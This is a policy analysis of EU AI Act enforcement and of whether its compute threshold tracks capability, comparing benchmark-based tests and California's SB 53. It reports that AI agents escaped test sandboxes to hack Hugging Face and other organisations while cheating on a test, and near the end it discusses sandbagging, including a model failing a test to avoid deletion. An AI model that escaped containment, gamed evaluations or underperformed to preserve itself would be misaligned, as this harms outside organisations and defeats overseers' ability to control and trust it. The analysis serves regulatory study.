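The AI Office's questions depended on a provider's legal status. It asked about Article 55 only if the provider had a systemic-risk model, a classification that in practice depends mainly on training compute. Within each class, officials chose which providers to question based on their conduct, such as a missing summary or an unanswered enquiry. No public account mentions a company that the AI Office singled out because its model scored highly on a test. As Virkkunen described them, even the safety questions were more about the protections around a model than about its capabilities. The requests are not public, so they may contain questions about capability that she did not mention.

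### Agents outside their test environments

A month before these requests, two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment. Stan reports that they used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to cheat on the test they were taking. That summer, an Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

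More cases emerged in September. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had left messages on a wiki in Graz, Austria, and researchers described a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, which distributes software for the Ruby programming language.

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI did notify the EU of the attack under the AI Act. Both accounts could be true if the notice arrived after the blog post.

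On 7 September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had submitted a later incident report, about the wiki, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when. Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before confirming it publicly. Those dates matter because the Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

On 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He was describing the Commission's powers under Article 93 and did not announce a decision to use them.

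In October, Virkkunen said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, which she did not name, had received formal requests (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office considered them insufficient. It is unclear whether the two companies received their requests in August or later. In September, the Commission had said only that it was in close contact with both.

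OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the whole Code, but officials still questioned them formally. Unlike the copyright requests, these questions came after the companies' models had attacked real organisations, which showed the models' capability as well as a failure of containment. Legal status still determined which duties officials could ask about.

### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

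In Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Constantin reports that lawyers think the Commission has no power over tests in which a model escapes, because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research and testing before release. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) makes a related argument, describing the escaped models as internal ones that their developers did not plan to release and so had not placed on the market.

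That argument is weaker for at least one of the OpenAI models, which Stan identifies as Sol, the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU, its tests of Sol took place after release. Much may therefore depend on which versions were on the EU market in July, but Cornelißen reports that the Commission declined to discuss which are available there.

The Commission could reply that the systemic-risk duties for an unreleased model begin during training, but that view comes from its Guidelines, which cannot override Article 2(8). The article makes an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data. An agent that escapes from a simulated environment and attacks a live company hardly fits that definition, although the phrase alone might seem to cover it.

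The companies could also object that the July incidents happened before Article 101 took effect. The duties already applied to models released since August 2025, but a fine for a breach that predated the power to impose it would be open to challenge. The Commission would probably have a stronger case if it fined the provider of a model already on sale for a failure that continued after 2 August, such as inadequate security or an incomplete incident report.

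### Formal cases in preparation

As of early December 2026, the incidents had led to formal requests for information under the Act, but the Commission had not announced any order, recall or fine because of them. The Commission said the scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control. In November, Uuk reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

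On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the AI Office was preparing the first formal cases under the Act, against OpenAI and Anthropic. The cases could open in December, though the decision might slip into January, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026).

Opening a case would not establish that either company broke the law, and a fine would probably take a long time. The Commission's early cases under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, also took time. It opened one against X within months of gaining its powers over the largest platforms, but none led to a fine in the first year.

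## Does the compute line keep up with capability?

The 10^25 FLOP threshold dates from December 2023, when negotiators agreed on the Act. They probably chose it to capture the most advanced models of the time, according to Erben and colleagues. Since then, developers have trained much larger models and found ways to make smaller ones more capable.

### How many models are above 10^25

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, lists 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Developers had announced four of them by the December 2023 agreement: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The list ends in mid-2025, so the count rose about eightfold in a year and a half.

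The total is approximate, because few developers publish their training compute. Epoch AI has numerical estimates for 25 of the models, and six of those are so close to the threshold that a 30% error could put them below it. It includes the other eight, such as OpenAI's o3, because of how well they perform and how much hardware their developers have. It also names 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but cannot rule out.

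Epoch AI estimated the compute of some language models from their benchmark scores, whereas the law infers capability from compute. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Epoch AI does not appear to have published a newer list. *Epoch AI May 2026*, a news brief from the technology company Tech Jack Solutions, reports that the number rose from 12 to more than 30 in under two weeks that spring. That can't be right, since Epoch AI had already counted 33 a year earlier. The true number in December 2026 is almost certainly well above 33, because models never leave the list and developers have kept training large ones.

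Forecasts of how many models will exceed the compute threshold vary widely. Erben and colleagues' projections for 10^25 FLOP, made for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives narrower projections for 10^26 FLOP, a threshold ten times higher. The first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

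| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment stalls | About 10 | 61 |
| Past trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Investment booms | About 80 | 528 |

If the middle projection grows at a steady rate, it reaches about 60 models by the start of 2028 and 120 a year later. The number of models above 10^25 must be higher. These projections also cover only "notable" models, such as widely cited or record-setting ones, so they leave out many models well behind the leaders.

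### Why the class keeps growing

The Act reserves the upper class for models that match the most advanced ones, but the compute threshold that usually decides membership has not changed. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In December 2023, the largest model on its list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or five times the threshold. The largest it now knows of is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or fifty times. Some developers may have trained larger models without disclosing it.

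As chips get cheaper, companies behind the leaders also train models above the compute threshold, and a model that has crossed it stays above it. The class therefore comes to include every large model since 2023, even those that are no longer advanced.

The number of models near the frontier grows much more slowly than the number above a fixed compute threshold. In Epoch AI's middle projection for 2030, a total of 235 notable models have passed 10^26 FLOP, but only 11 of that year's models use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. Those 11 are much closer to what the Act means by "the most advanced".

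### More ability from the same compute

The compute threshold falls behind the leading models, and the capability it corresponds to also rises. Developers keep improving their data, architectures and training methods, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today can do more than one trained with the same amount of compute in 2023.

Models trained with quite different amounts of compute can perform alike, as two cases from a test of Epoch AI's method for estimating compute from benchmark scores suggest. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the threshold, but its scores suggested 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. DeepSeek-V2 took 10^24 FLOP and scored like a model trained with 4.6 times as much. The method is imprecise, and its estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was too low, so these cases don't support a stronger conclusion.

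Price data suggest the same trend. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Some of the drop comes from cheaper chips and competition, but some comes from smaller models reaching scores that once required large ones.

### Training after pre-training

The regularities that link compute to performance come from pre-training. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, reported that later training usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The largest figure they knew of was about 14%, excluding one small robotics model. They advised regulators to leave later training out of the compute total, even though the improvements from it could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

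Reinforcement learning soon changed those proportions, most visibly in DeepSeek's R1. Erben and colleagues admit that they probably wouldn't have expected this a year earlier. They find that once later training is involved, compute is only weakly related to average performance across many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single task.

R1 also appears to fall below the 10^25 FLOP threshold despite being close to the frontier in capability. Its base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If later training made up a fifth of the total, R1 used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold. Yet Epoch AI (2026) cites R1 as an example of Chinese open models closing the gap with American frontier models that were only months older.

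The Commission could handle one such model as an exception, by designation. Erben and colleagues consider a worse possibility, in which companies stop training larger base models and instead improve old ones with later training that uses little compute. The compute threshold would then be useless for anticipating new capabilities. They saw no sign of this in 2025, because the leading developers were still increasing their training compute.

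### Compute spent on answers

A model can also do better by using more compute when it answers, and the Act doesn't count this compute. OpenAI's o1, for example, works through a problem at length before it replies, and agents may try several approaches and check the results.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of programming problem 20% of the time, and a test program can check whether a solution is correct. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The user gets a far more capable tool, although the model's parameters and training compute have not changed.

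Epoch AI did not try to estimate the training compute of o1 and similar models from their scores, partly because a high score may come from heavy training, long answers or both.

Long answers are also becoming cheaper to provide. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity overall. The 4.6-fold figure measures the total work agents could do, not how much any one model has improved. Using more computing to answer can trigger a new risk assessment under the Code of Practice, but only for systemic-risk models.

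### The dispute over compute thresholds

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that the compute thresholds break with the principle that a law should not favour one technical design over another. They wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank. Amazon and Microsoft, which have an interest in the outcome, supported the project, but the authors alone are responsible for the paper's conclusions.

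One of their objections is that a simple numerical threshold leads companies and officials to focus on whether a model has crossed it instead of whether the model is dangerous. Companies may also try to stay below it. The counting rules partly support this worry, since a provider can lower its compute total by publishing its synthetic data.

They also expect the threshold to misclassify models in both directions. An outdated model above it is subject to duties that may be unnecessary, while a small model made from a large one may fall below it despite probably inheriting some of the large model's risks. They think such errors will become more common because many companies now improve their models through better data, reinforcement learning and distillation, or combine several small models into one product.

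Heim and Koessler had already accepted that compute is a crude measure of capability and an even cruder measure of risk. They defend it as a starting point for regulators because a developer can estimate training compute with very little effort before it has a model. Cutting compute to avoid the rules usually makes the model worse. Compute also tracks spending, so the duties mostly fall on companies that can afford them. Capability tests and risk estimates would be more accurate, but they require a finished model and much more work.

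They therefore recommend that regulators use compute as an "initial filter" to choose which models to examine, then decide from the examination which safeguards the developer needs. Distillation weakens their claim that evading the threshold makes a model worse, because a company with a strong teacher model can train a capable student with little compute of its own. But the company still needs access to the teacher, which somebody had to train.

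Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as another simple threshold. They consider it easier to measure and much harder to game, and it reflects the idea that risk grows with the number of people exposed. Heim and Koessler see it as useful only in addition to compute, because a model has no users before its release. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports their point. The OpenAI models that carried it out were taking a test at the time, so the number of customers made no difference to the harm.

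Whether growth in compute still matters depends partly on which companies one looks at. Meyers and colleagues are right that many developers now compete by other means, but Epoch AI's figures show that the leaders have kept increasing their training compute. Erben and colleagues also note that developers have tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models. Compute may therefore remain a fairly good way to find the best models while becoming a worse way to rank the many models behind them.

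Meyers and colleagues also accept that the threshold helped the Commission get started. They expect it to matter less as officials gain experience, since only a manageable number of companies make such models. EU merger control, by contrast, still needs simple thresholds because it covers companies from the whole economy.

The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from just 12 developers. But each developer may have several models, and the AI Office has few people to examine them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. A small office needs a threshold to limit how many models it examines, but a threshold that nearly every large model meets saves it little work.

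The idea of a filter also only partly describes the Act's threshold, because crossing it has unusually heavy consequences for a filter. Heim and Koessler advised that regulators may impose precautionary safeguards at a compute threshold if they can remove them later, and they thought the Act largely followed this advice. But crossing 10^25 FLOP brings all the systemic-risk duties at once, and they are hard to remove.

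### Raising or lowering the figure

People who want to keep a compute threshold can still disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Erben and colleagues ask whether its purpose is to find the models at the frontier or every model above a certain level of ability. Finding frontier models would mean raising the threshold as leading developers use more compute, while finding every model above a certain level would mean lowering it as better methods achieve the same ability with less.

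The second purpose could have a drastic effect. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after three years a developer could match a 2023 model trained with 10^25 FLOP using only about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. A threshold at that level would be close to the 10^23 figure for general-purpose models, and the two classes would almost merge.

The Act's definition supports the first purpose, since it compares a model with the most advanced ones. Erben and colleagues also favour it, and would aim to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because the current one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and keeping it would overload the regulator. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, after using other powers such as designation.

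A higher threshold would also exempt older models that may still be able to cause harm. Heim and Koessler mention two factors that affect how much this matters: how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with attacks and failures. If hospitals and power companies had used AI to fix the security holes that an older model can find, that would be a good reason to regulate the model less closely, and a much better one than the existence of a stronger model.

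### Changing the figure by delegated act

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change, but does not specify whether they should raise or lower the threshold. The Commission can use the same power to supplement the benchmarks and indicators for the class.

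Under Article 97, the European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If the compute of leading models grows fivefold a year, it increases by about 50% in three months and more than doubles in six. The new threshold would therefore be somewhat out of date when it took effect, unless the Commission set it with future models in mind.

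Developers also need warning of changes to the threshold, since a training run may take two to six months. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year and publishing a projected range for future ones. They would prefer a permanent expert body to follow the evidence between reviews, although this would leave companies less certain about when the threshold might next change.

### What each option would capture

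The table applies four possible rules to seven models. The compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates, except for R1's, which comes from the calculation above. The third rule sets the threshold at a tenth of the largest known run, or 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The fourth is an invented combination that covers every model above 10^26 FLOP and any model above 10^24 FLOP with at least 20 million EU users.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above a tenth of the largest run | Above 10^26, or above 10^24 with 20 million users |
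|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | No | No | No | If widely used |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No | If widely used |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No | If widely used |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No | If widely used |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes | If widely used |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

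Raising the threshold to 10^26 would be the simplest change. Of the 25 models for which Epoch AI has a numerical estimate, only Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 would remain above it, and the estimate for Opus 4 is uncertain enough that it might drop out too. Companies could still plan around a fixed number. But if the leaders' compute grows fivefold a year, it increases tenfold in about 17 months, so the threshold would soon be as far behind them as before. Epoch AI's middle projection is 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, which is more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues want to cover.

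A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would keep pace with the leaders automatically, but each company's duties would depend on what another company did. If someone trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26 and all seven models in the table would immediately fall below it. Erben and colleagues add that a leading developer could time its disclosure of a large run to move the threshold. Other companies would also need to know the threshold, but publishing it would reveal the size of the leader's run.

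Basing the threshold on the general trend among leading models would reduce these problems. It is unclear whether the Commission's power to "amend the thresholds" lets it replace a number with a formula. It would be safer to calculate a new number from the trend at each review and adopt it in the usual way.

Neither of these changes would capture R1. An additional indicator could, but a user count has its own weaknesses. If R1 had 25 million users in the EU, it would enter the class, but if five million of them moved to a competitor, it would be about to drop out. Its developer could not know before training whether the rule would apply. A user count could not trigger the early notification that the Act requires, so it would have to supplement the compute threshold rather than replace it.

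Heim and Koessler discuss another measure, "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for the efficiency of the methods. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP using methods four times as efficient as those of 2023 would count as 2 × 10^25 FLOP. This would account directly for progress in algorithms, but someone would have to establish how much more efficient the methods are. Erben and colleagues describe experiments to do this on the largest models as prohibitively expensive.

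If the threshold were raised to 10^26 FLOP or tied to the largest training run, the late and mediocre model, which its developer plans to train with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, would fall outside the class, and the developer would not have to rebut the presumption. Neither change would help identify a small model that performs unusually well.

### California's two conditions

California's Senate Bill 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, already uses the higher figure. As Schwab and colleagues explain, it defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it has two tiers. The heavier duties, including publishing a framework for catastrophic risks, apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers of frontier models must still publish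 some information and report critical safety incidents.

Suppose two companies each train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. One has revenue of $2 billion, and the other, a well-funded startup, has revenue of $50 million. In California, only the first has to publish a risk framework. Under the EU Act, both models are above the threshold, so both companies have the same systemic-risk duties.

California's revenue condition protects small companies and is easy to check, but revenue tracks capability even less closely than compute does. A new company can have a dangerous model before it has much income. The condition makes more sense as a judgement about who can bear the cost of regulation.

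The difference between the two compute figures matters for developers outside the United States and China. Using estimates published up to 30 July 2026, Schwab and colleagues place the French company Mistral AI and the Canadian company Cohere below California's threshold. Mistral Large 2, however, is above the EU's threshold. If the EU adopted California's figure of 10^26, Mistral, the EU's best-known developer, could leave the upper class, which might make the change attractive to some governments for reasons unrelated to risk.

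### What the Commission has done so far

In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relied on an internal note that the news service MLex had seen. The top priority was the procedural law for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, which has since taken effect. The Commission had given lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, but it was unclear whether this ruled out adopting them in 2026.

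Revising the compute threshold first is convenient, because the Commission can change a number faster than it can specify what makes a model one of the most advanced. But this order is a little backward, since the Commission has no firm basis for choosing a higher or lower figure without a clearer account of what that class of models is for.

By April, the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, even though experts and EU governments had urged it to. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that the threshold reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier and that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. He saw the issue as an early test of whether the Act could adapt to the market while staying predictable for companies.

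Enforcement then began with the old threshold. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), a report on the Commission's 31 July announcement, covers the duties for the most advanced models but mentions no new threshold.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act to change the threshold or announced a date for one. One reason to wait is that companies have only just become subject to fines. Another is that raising the threshold soon after AI agents escaped from their tests could look like a retreat. But Article 51(3) requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the compute used to train the leading models has grown at least tenfold since the Act's negotiators settled on 10^25.

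## Could the law test capability directly?

The Act defines general-purpose models by their competence and allows the Commission to identify high-impact capabilities with benchmarks, but it lacks an agreed test. In October 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre released six studies by outside experts to inform how officials apply the Act. One proposes a test for identifying general-purpose models, and another proposes a test for identifying those with systemic risk. Neither proposal is Commission policy or recommends a particular cut-off.

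### Measuring generality

For the lower class, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, start from a list of 14 abilities that earlier researchers had adapted from the psychology of human intelligence. They keep the four they consider most relevant:

- attention and search, such as finding the relevant item in a stream of data
- comprehension and expression
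- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, such as generalising from examples
- quantitative and logical reasoning

They leave out abilities such as navigation and physical movement, which a model can lack and still be useful for many tasks. They accept that a different selection could be defensible. Their procedure also excludes any model that can't take instructions for varied tasks, so it would presumably rule out a transcription model before testing.

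Burden and colleagues recommend ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), a procedure in which evaluators rate the questions before they rate the model. They reject averaging a model's accuracy over many benchmarks because benchmarks differ in difficulty, so 80% on one may be less impressive than 40% on another.

Each question gets a level for every ability it demands. Finding one date in a long contract might demand a lot of attention but hardly any reasoning. A language model assigns these levels using written rubrics, and human reviewers have checked its ratings. The collection contains more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks.

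To measure reasoning, evaluators drop the questions that require another ability more than reasoning. They then calculate how often the model succeeds at each level of difficulty. Its score is the level at which it succeeds half the time. If it answers 80% of the level 3 questions correctly, 50% at level 4 and 20% at level 5, it scores 4.

Burden and colleagues also want to tie the levels to human performance, so that about one person in 10 could answer a level 1 question, one in 1,000 a level 3 question, and so on. Evaluators could check the lower levels by paying people online to answer a few hundred questions. At level 5 they would need roughly 100,000 people to expect one correct answer, so Burden and colleagues suggest extrapolating from easier questions. The result would depend on whether the people tested were graduates, specialists or a cross-section of the public.

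### Fifteen models on one scale

The study illustrates the method with scores for 15 language models on the existing ADeLe scale, without the proposed human calibration. The "distilled" models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Babbage-002 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Davinci-002 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.26 |
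| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.84 |
| o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.40 |
| o1 | 5.33 | 5.19 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.61 | 1.56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.35 | 2.32 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 2.63 | 2.60 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 3.63 | 3.58 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.70 |
| Distilled 1.5B | 2.85 | 2.81 |
| Distilled 7B | 3.68 | 3.64 |
| Distilled 14B | 4.13 | 4.09 |
| Distilled 32B | 4.40 | 4.34 |

Within each family, larger models score higher, but the gains shrink. Llama's score rises by a full point from 11 to 90 billion parameters, but by only 0.1 from 90 to 405 billion. Size predicts scores much less reliably across families. The distilled model with 14 billion parameters outscores the Llama model with 405 billion, as one would expect if much of the distilled model's ability came from its teacher.

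Burden and colleagues also plot the scores against training compute and find that the scores generally rise with it. But the plot's compute axis runs only from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP, and training Llama 3.1 405B took nearly 4 × 10^25. The compute figure for the largest model therefore looks too low by a factor of at least a thousand, so the plot can't be used to convert a FLOP threshold into a capability score.

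### Averages and cut-offs

Someone then has to turn several domain scores into a yes or a no. Suppose a model scores 5 in three domains and 2 in reasoning, and the cut-off is 4. The arithmetic mean is (5 + 5 + 5 + 2) / 4, or 4.25, so the model passes. The harmonic mean, which gives low scores more weight, is 4 / (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/5 + 1/2), or about 3.64, so it fails. The geometric mean, the fourth root of the scores' product, is about 3.98, so it narrowly fails.

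Burden and colleagues suggest another rule, under which a model passes if it reaches the cut-off in at least three of the four domains. This model would pass. The rule seems closer to the Act, which requires competence at a "wide range" of tasks, not every kind of task.

The 15 real models have fairly even scores across domains, and the choice of average doesn't change how any of them is classified at the cut-offs the study tried, which ran from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.25. The number that pass depends heavily on the cut-off. By the arithmetic mean, eight models pass at 3.0 or 3.5, four at 4.0 and only o1 at 4.5.

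The study favours a threshold of about 4.0, partly because models that people intuitively regard as general-purpose, such as GPT-4o, would pass. But its table gives GPT-4o a score of 3.90, which would fail.

A cut-off of 4.0 would also exclude Llama 3.1 405B. That model is far above the 10^25 line, but only a general-purpose model can be classed as a systemic-risk model, so it would belong to neither class. Recital 98, by contrast, seems to cover even the Llama model with one billion parameters, which scores 1.61. A cut-off low enough to include that model would admit 13 of the 15 models.

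The Act's word "competently" fits the lower end of the 3-to-4 range better. If the levels were calibrated to humans as proposed, a cut-off of 4.0 would require a model to succeed half the time on questions that one person in 10,000 can answer. Few people would call that the minimum for competence. Burden and colleagues chose to examine that range to limit how many models qualify, which is a policy aim and not a finding about generality.

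### A score for the most advanced models

Models with systemic risk need a different kind of test, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) combines scores from several benchmarks into one number and compares it with a reference model's score.

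Their basket has six benchmarks, of which the illustration uses four:

- MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with ten options each.
- GPQA Diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour.
- MATH level 5 is the hardest part of a collection of mathematics problems.
- HumanEval has short programming tasks.

The other two give the model longer jobs, such as fixing faults in real software, and cost more to run.

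The weights come from principal component analysis. Suppose 33 students sit four exams. Students who do well in one tend to do well in the others, so a single overall mark captures much of the difference between them. Principal component analysis finds the weighting of the exams that spreads the students out as widely as possible. Hobbhahn and colleagues did this with 33 models, after adjusting each benchmark for its average and spread so that none would dominate just because its scores vary more. In the resulting formula, each of a model's results, written as a fraction, is multiplied by a weight. The score is the sum of the four products minus 5.25. For GPT-4o, the products are:

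| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-4o's result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.91 |
| GPQA Diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.44 |
| MATH level 5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.79 |

They add up to 6.23, so GPT-4o scores about 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. The study uses 0.99 as the cut-off and calls the choice of GPT-4o arbitrary.

The single score accounts for 69% of the variation between the models' results. The rest comes from differences in their strengths, such as being better at programming than at science, and the score doesn't capture most of this.

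The weighting makes little difference. After the adjustment for spread, the four benchmarks count almost equally, and a plain average of the four results puts the same models above GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a simplified version along these lines, which a small company could calculate with simple arithmetic.

### What the score would have changed

Nine of the 33 models match or exceed GPT-4o, counting GPT-4o itself. OpenAI's o3-mini comes first with 3.11. The comparison with compute is more interesting, because four of the models swap places:

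| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Score | At least GPT-4o's 0.99? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | 1.83 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | No | 1.11 | Yes |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | 0.94 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | 0.52 | No |

The compute presumption covers the two weaker models but not the two stronger ones. These four models were chosen because compute and capability rank them differently, so we can't tell from them how often this happens, but they are well-known models from large developers.

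To save effort, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest testing in tiers. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is excluded. The rest take GPQA Diamond, with a minimum score of 40%, and MATH level 5, with a minimum of 45%. Only models that pass this stage take the tests that require the most effort. If failing either of the middle tests is enough to exclude a model, these rules cut the 33 models to 14 and then to 11, without excluding any of the nine.

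They would update the benchmarks, the cut-off and the testing instructions every six months. A model could then leave the class once others had overtaken it, which fits the Act's relative definition much better than a compute total that never falls. The developer of a late and mediocre model could also point to a published score instead of guessing how large a gap the Commission wants to see.

### How robust the ranking is

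Hobbhahn and colleagues tested whether the ranking stays similar when the data change. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on the order of every pair of models and 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on.

| Change | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random errors of about 2.5 percentage points in every result | 0.97 |
| Random errors of about 5 points | 0.91 |
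| Removing one benchmark | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Keeping only two benchmarks | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| Removing 30 of the 33 models, chosen at random | 0.81 on average |

A tau of 0.91 means that about 23 of the 528 pairs changed order. The authors conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, though they call the analysis preliminary.

For a law, stability near the cut-off matters more than stability across the whole ranking. Models as far apart as o3-mini and Llama 2 are easy to rank, but Mistral Large missed GPT-4o's score by only 0.05. Another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, or about three questions, would have closed that gap. With random errors of 2.5 points in each result, the smallest tested, Mistral Large would overtake GPT-4o roughly 40% of the time. Random error could therefore determine whether all the duties for systemic-risk models apply.

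Compute estimates are uncertain too and may be off by 30%, but a careful provider can usually narrow them down by checking its records. Narrowing down a benchmark score requires running the tests again, and a small real difference may still be hard to separate from noise.

### When the best models run out of questions

A benchmark stops being useful for ranking models once they all get nearly everything right, which researchers call saturation. The formula's maximum is about 4.9, for a model with perfect results on all four benchmarks. In early 2025, o3-mini scored 97% on HumanEval and 95% on MATH level 5. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought it plausible that, by May of that year, HumanEval no longer separated the leading models. By spring 2026, the top models scored between the high 80s and 90% on MMLU-Pro, according to Tech Jack Solutions.

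The proposal would retire a benchmark when the three best models are within one percentage point of its ceiling. That is late, because if a tenth of the answer key were wrong, models could stop improving at 90% and the benchmark would still count as usable unless officials used their discretion to lower the ceiling.

Saturation is a bigger problem for the upper class than for the lower one. To identify the most advanced models, officials constantly need new questions that only those models can answer. For the lower class, they only have to separate broadly competent models from the rest, and a test can keep doing that long after the most advanced models have mastered it. ADeLe also lets evaluators add harder questions without changing the scale.

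Compute can't saturate, since a larger training run always gives a larger number, but the same number corresponds to more capability every year.

### Failing on purpose

A company that wants to avoid the upper class could get a poor result on purpose by training the model to do badly on one benchmark, or by testing it carelessly. Hobbhahn and colleagues answer that a low score would embarrass the company in front of its customers. They would also ban training on the test questions and replace the company's result if officials got a much better one with the same method.

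The argument from reputation is weaker than it looks, because a company could truthfully advertise a high result from elaborate prompting and report a lower one from the official procedure. Checks by officials would work better, but the Commission's evaluation unit, which would have to carry them out, is small.

Keeping the benchmark questions secret would make cheating harder, but it would also prevent a company from working out its own status. Being able to do so is the main attraction of a compute threshold. As a compromise, the study proposes publishing the benchmarks and letting the authority hold back some questions for spot checks.

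A model may also underperform without its developer wanting it to. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that worked out all the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. At the start of 2026, there was little evidence of this outside contrived tests. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of findings by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that models could underperform when prompted to, but that there was no evidence yet that they tried to do so spontaneously.

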